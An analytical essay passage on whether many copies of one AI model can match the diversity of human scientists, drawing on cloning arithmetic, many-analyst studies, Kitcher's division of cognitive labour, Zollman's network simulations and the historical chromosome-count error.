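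The diversity would come mostly from differences between clans. Each clan would move into the work that suited it, and extreme talents that now appear once might appear in every generation. Members of one clan would still disagree about politics, because genes influence political and religious values less than they influence most traits. The low twin correlation for social values in the table fits this.

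Gwern also simulated a million originals with a hundred clones of each, for a trait with a heritability (h²) of 0.5. The trait's standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.77, but only because of a mistake in the code, which sets the standard deviation of individual variation to 1 − √h², or 0.29, when it should be √(1 − h²), or 0.71. With the correct value the trait's standard deviation stays at 1, so cloning a million different people equally often does not reduce variety in a single trait.

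The number of originals is what matters. If k people picked at random each found a large clan of the same size, the expected variance across the whole population is

1 − h²/k

For a trait with a heritability of 0.5, a population cloned from one original has half the normal variance, while two originals give 75% and five give 90%. Gwern accepts that variety shrinks when there are only a few originals, but the essay is about a world with millions of them, whereas an organisation that runs ten thousand copies of one model has only one.

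These percentages overstate how much variety a second or a fifth model would add. By this formula, a handful of different models would restore most of what was lost, but the formula assumes that the originals differ as much as people picked at random, and even models from different companies share many of their errors.

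## What shared scientific training shows

Copying a model is like duplicating an adult who has finished an education, so scientists from one discipline may be a better comparison than twins. These scientists learn from the same textbooks, often from the same few teachers, and still disagree, choose different projects and make different discoveries. Yet whole fields have also shared a false belief for decades. The analogy can therefore support either side, and its usefulness depends on whether copies could also have what makes scientists differ.

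### One dataset, many teams

Several studies have given many teams the same data and compared their results. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, recruited 29 teams with 61 analysts to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, a question that Bertran and colleagues later put to AI agents. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not.

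That range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The highest estimate had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and 26 of the 29 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.48. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. But the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

The analysts' known traits explained little of the spread. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data correlated only weakly with their results (0.14), which could easily be chance. Expert teams disagreed with each other about as much as less expert ones, and so did teams whose methods their peers rated highly.

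*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, using the survey that Miao and colleagues later gave to AI agents. The teams fitted 1,253 statistical models that produced usable estimates. About a quarter of these estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, since some drew one for each measure of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

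The researchers' traits, including expertise and prior beliefs, explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates. Adding the teams' recorded choices of method still left 95.2% unexplained. That figure includes variation among the many models that a single team ran, and the unexplained share of the differences between teams was 82.4%.

Some of the spread in the teams' results may come from testing different hypotheses rather than from disagreement. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the survey covered six policies and the data included two measures of immigration, so the teams tested several hypotheses. Immigration could affect support for public housing without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis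 and some suitable data, not to find the best possible test. Their reply describes ordinary research fairly, but it doesn't establish how much the teams disagreed about any one quantity.

Unlike the experiments with clonal fish, neither study can measure repeatability, because neither had a team forget its work and start again. A team might have made different choices on another day. If so, copies that differed only in their random seeds might produce a similar spread.

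### Whether researchers found what they wanted to find

Breznau later reached a different conclusion about the immigration study. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, sorted 71 of the teams by whether their members wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. Nine teams were anti-immigration and 31 were pro-immigration. Pro-immigration teams' estimates were higher by 0.085 on a standardised scale, after adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills and experience. Five choices of method, such as whether to count immigrants already in a country or new arrivals, accounted for 68% of this gap. Borjas and Breznau argue that the first analysis missed the effect because it held the choice of method constant, and political views affect the results through that choice.

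Without the adjustments, the gap was only 0.033. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer significant. They estimated 84 versions of the analysis, and according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, only the original and two close variants showed a significant effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because its result can depend on how four teams are treated.

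In the comparison between AI personas and 42 of these human teams, Miao and colleagues describe the gap between the teams as ideological. But according to their methods section, they labelled a team anti-immigration if it strongly believed the hypothesis beforehand, and pro-immigration if it did not. A researcher can favour immigration and still expect it to weaken support for welfare. The human benchmark therefore reflects differences in the teams' expectations more than differences in their politics.

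If the teams' beliefs and skills explain so little, it is hard to know which personas would reproduce the rest of the variety. Much of it may come from small habits that no one would think to put in a prompt. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review, describes a brain-imaging study in which 70 teams received the same data and no two prepared it the same way.

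### What students take from their teachers

Students seem to benefit more from learning their advisers' general skills than from adopting their topics. In *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) used records of nearly 40,000 scientists and found that students whose mentors later won prizes were two to four times as likely to reach the top of their profession as comparable students of comparable mentors who won none. But the most successful students worked on their own topics and wrote few papers with their mentors. This may be because able students find it easier to become independent. The study measured students' success but did not measure whether they shared their mentors' assumptions.

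Senior scientists can also keep a whole field narrow. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After each death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

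A field can teach its students an error, as biology did with the number of human chromosomes. In 1923, the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48, and textbooks repeated this for more than thirty years. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used better methods of spreading out the chromosomes and published the correct number, 46, in 1956. They mentioned that some colleagues had already stopped a study of embryonic liver cells because they kept counting 46 chromosomes and could not find all 48.

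Those colleagues saw the right answer on their slides but thought the slides were faulty. In terms of Bayes' rule, their likelihood ratio was wrong, so more slides of the same kind would not have helped. The error also delayed other work. In 1959, Jérôme Lejeune and others found 47 chromosomes in people with Down's syndrome, which no one could have recognised as one too many while 48 was thought to be normal.

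Poor techniques caused the original miscount, so shared training better explains why the error persisted than how it began. It persisted among people from many countries, with different upbringings and temperaments, so ordinary human variety did not guarantee that someone would notice it. Copies of a model would have been even less likely to do so.

### Why a community should back more than one theory

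In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide its members between rival methods. In one of his examples, chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule can work from X-ray images or guess at structures by building models. Each extra person adds less to a method's chance of success than the one before, so the community can do better by putting some people on the less promising method.

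Suppose there are ten scientists. If n of them use method A and m use method B, let the chances of success be

A: 0.6 × n/(n + 1)

B: 0.4 × m/(m + 1)

and let the two methods succeed or fail independently.

| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| 9 | 1 | 54% | 20% | 63% |
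| 6 | 4 | 51% | 32% | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 36% | 36% |

Moving one scientist from A to B raises the community's chance of success from 55% to 63%, and the best division is six to four. But if each scientist picks the method more likely to work, all ten will pick A, even if they are perfectly rational and agree about all the odds.

Kitcher argued that ambition can solve the problem. Suppose each method that works earns a prize, split equally among the scientists who used it. If everyone uses A, each scientist can expect 0.055 of a prize, while the first to switch to B can expect 0.2. Scientists keep switching until six use A and four use B, when nobody gains by switching.

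This argument doesn't require the scientists to think differently from one another. Ten identical copies could divide themselves in the same way if they pursued credit and moved one at a time. If they all moved at once, they would all end up on B. This is probably the best argument that a group of copies can have a healthy division of labour. However, it assumes that someone has already thought of both methods and knows roughly how promising each one is.

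### How fast communication can end a search

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, simulated what happens to such a division when results spread. His simulated scientists chose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that, unknown to them, was slightly better. Each used whichever treatment looked better so far, then learned from its own results and those of its neighbours in a network. Groups whose members saw everyone's results decided faster than groups whose members saw only two neighbours' results, but more often settled on the worse treatment.

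As a simplified example, suppose the old treatment works for 50% of patients and the new one for 60%. A team that tries the new one on ten patients has a 17% chance of seeing fewer than five recover. If the other teams read this unlucky result before they start, they may all stay with the old treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. This differs from an information cascade, in which people have their own evidence but ignore it. If ten teams each run their own trial before reading the others' results, the chance that all ten are this unlucky is about 1 in 60 million.

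In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that strong initial beliefs can also protect a search, because stubborn scientists keep testing an option after others have dropped it. He used the dispute over peptic ulcers as his example, as Singer and Garzino Demo later did. But combining stubbornness with slow communication did harm, because the group kept disagreeing for too long. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that slow communication helps mainly on hard problems, where the options are close and the samples and groups are small.

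AI copies are more prone to this problem than people with varied beliefs. Copies that start with the same confidence in a treatment and read the same results will tend to give up on it at the same time.

### When every scientist asks the same AI

In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 scientists who could consult one AI. Each scientist made 20 yes-or-no choices about beliefs, tools and methods. The value of each choice depended on five others, so a change that helped one scientist could hurt another. In each round, a scientist might copy a more successful colleague or try changing one choice at random.

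The AI could advise on only four of the 20 choices. The researchers compared two kinds of advice:

- The common AI passed on the four settings of a leading scientist, whoever was asking.
- The personalised AI tried all 16 combinations of the four settings and recommended the best one for that scientist's other choices.

O'Brien and colleagues measured diversity as the average share of choices on which two scientists differed, which began at 0.5. With the common AI, diversity fell faster than with no AI, and the community got stuck on a poorer solution. With the personalised AI and a consultation rate of 25%, diversity fell about as slowly as with no AI, and the community did better than any other.

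When 75% of scientists had the personalised AI, the community got good early results but then stagnated. The community did best when only half the scientists had the AI, because the other half kept exploring.

Part of the harm came from lost time. In one version of the model, scientists consulted the AI instead of running their own experiments. Without an AI they experimented in 75% of rounds, but when they consulted it in 75% of rounds, they experimented in only 19% (0.75 × 0.25). Late in the search the AI could seldom suggest an improvement, so most of those consultations wasted a round. A real scientist can ask a question in a minute and still run an experiment that day. Frequent consultation also remained useful when each choice depended on ten others instead of five.

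A copy depends on its weights far more than these scientists depended on their AI. A copy's answers vary with its context, so its weights are more like the personalised AI than the common one. But the simulated AI tested each suggestion against its true value for the scientist who asked. A language model usually has to estimate what would work, and if the estimate is wrong for a reason unrelated to the context, every copy will make the same mistake.

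### What someone would have to supply

Scientists with the same training still have different colleagues, incentives, temperaments and upbringings, without anyone planning it. An organisation that wants AI copies to differ in these ways has to create those differences itself.

Of the things that make scientists differ, having different colleagues is the easiest to reproduce with AI copies. An organisation can divide its copies into groups, give each group its own memory and delay the exchange of results. That might keep the copies from settling on one answer too early, as Zollman describes, although every group would begin with the same favourite ideas.

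Incentives are harder to use with AI copies, because a copy has no career and can't spend a prize. A share of the credit would influence a copy only if its prompt told it to seek credit or its training had made it do so. A manager who knows the rival methods can get the same division of work more simply by assigning, for example, six copies to method A and four to method B.

Temperament matters most when an idea is doing badly, as the bacterial theory of ulcers was for years. The Claude teams that began with five different ideas soon lost their extra diversity. Requiring each copy to stay with its approach for a fixed period would imitate stubbornness. This would waste some work, but it could help even if the copies felt no conviction.

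Upbringing is the hardest to replace. A physicist who moves into biology has spent years learning to read evidence differently from biologists, and a copy would not learn to do this from a physicist's notes alone. Random material may help a little, as it did in the LifeMem study, but it is unclear whether unusual reading would lead a copy to doubt something it was trained to treat as settled.

The human chromosome count shows how hard it could be to get an independent check from a copy of a model. A laboratory in 1950 could have given its slides to a careful student who had never read that the answer was 48. Every copy of a model trained on the textbooks of the time would have had that number in its weights, so none could have taken the student's place. Telling a copy to ignore the number might have helped, but simple counting software or a model trained on other material would have been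 a safer check.
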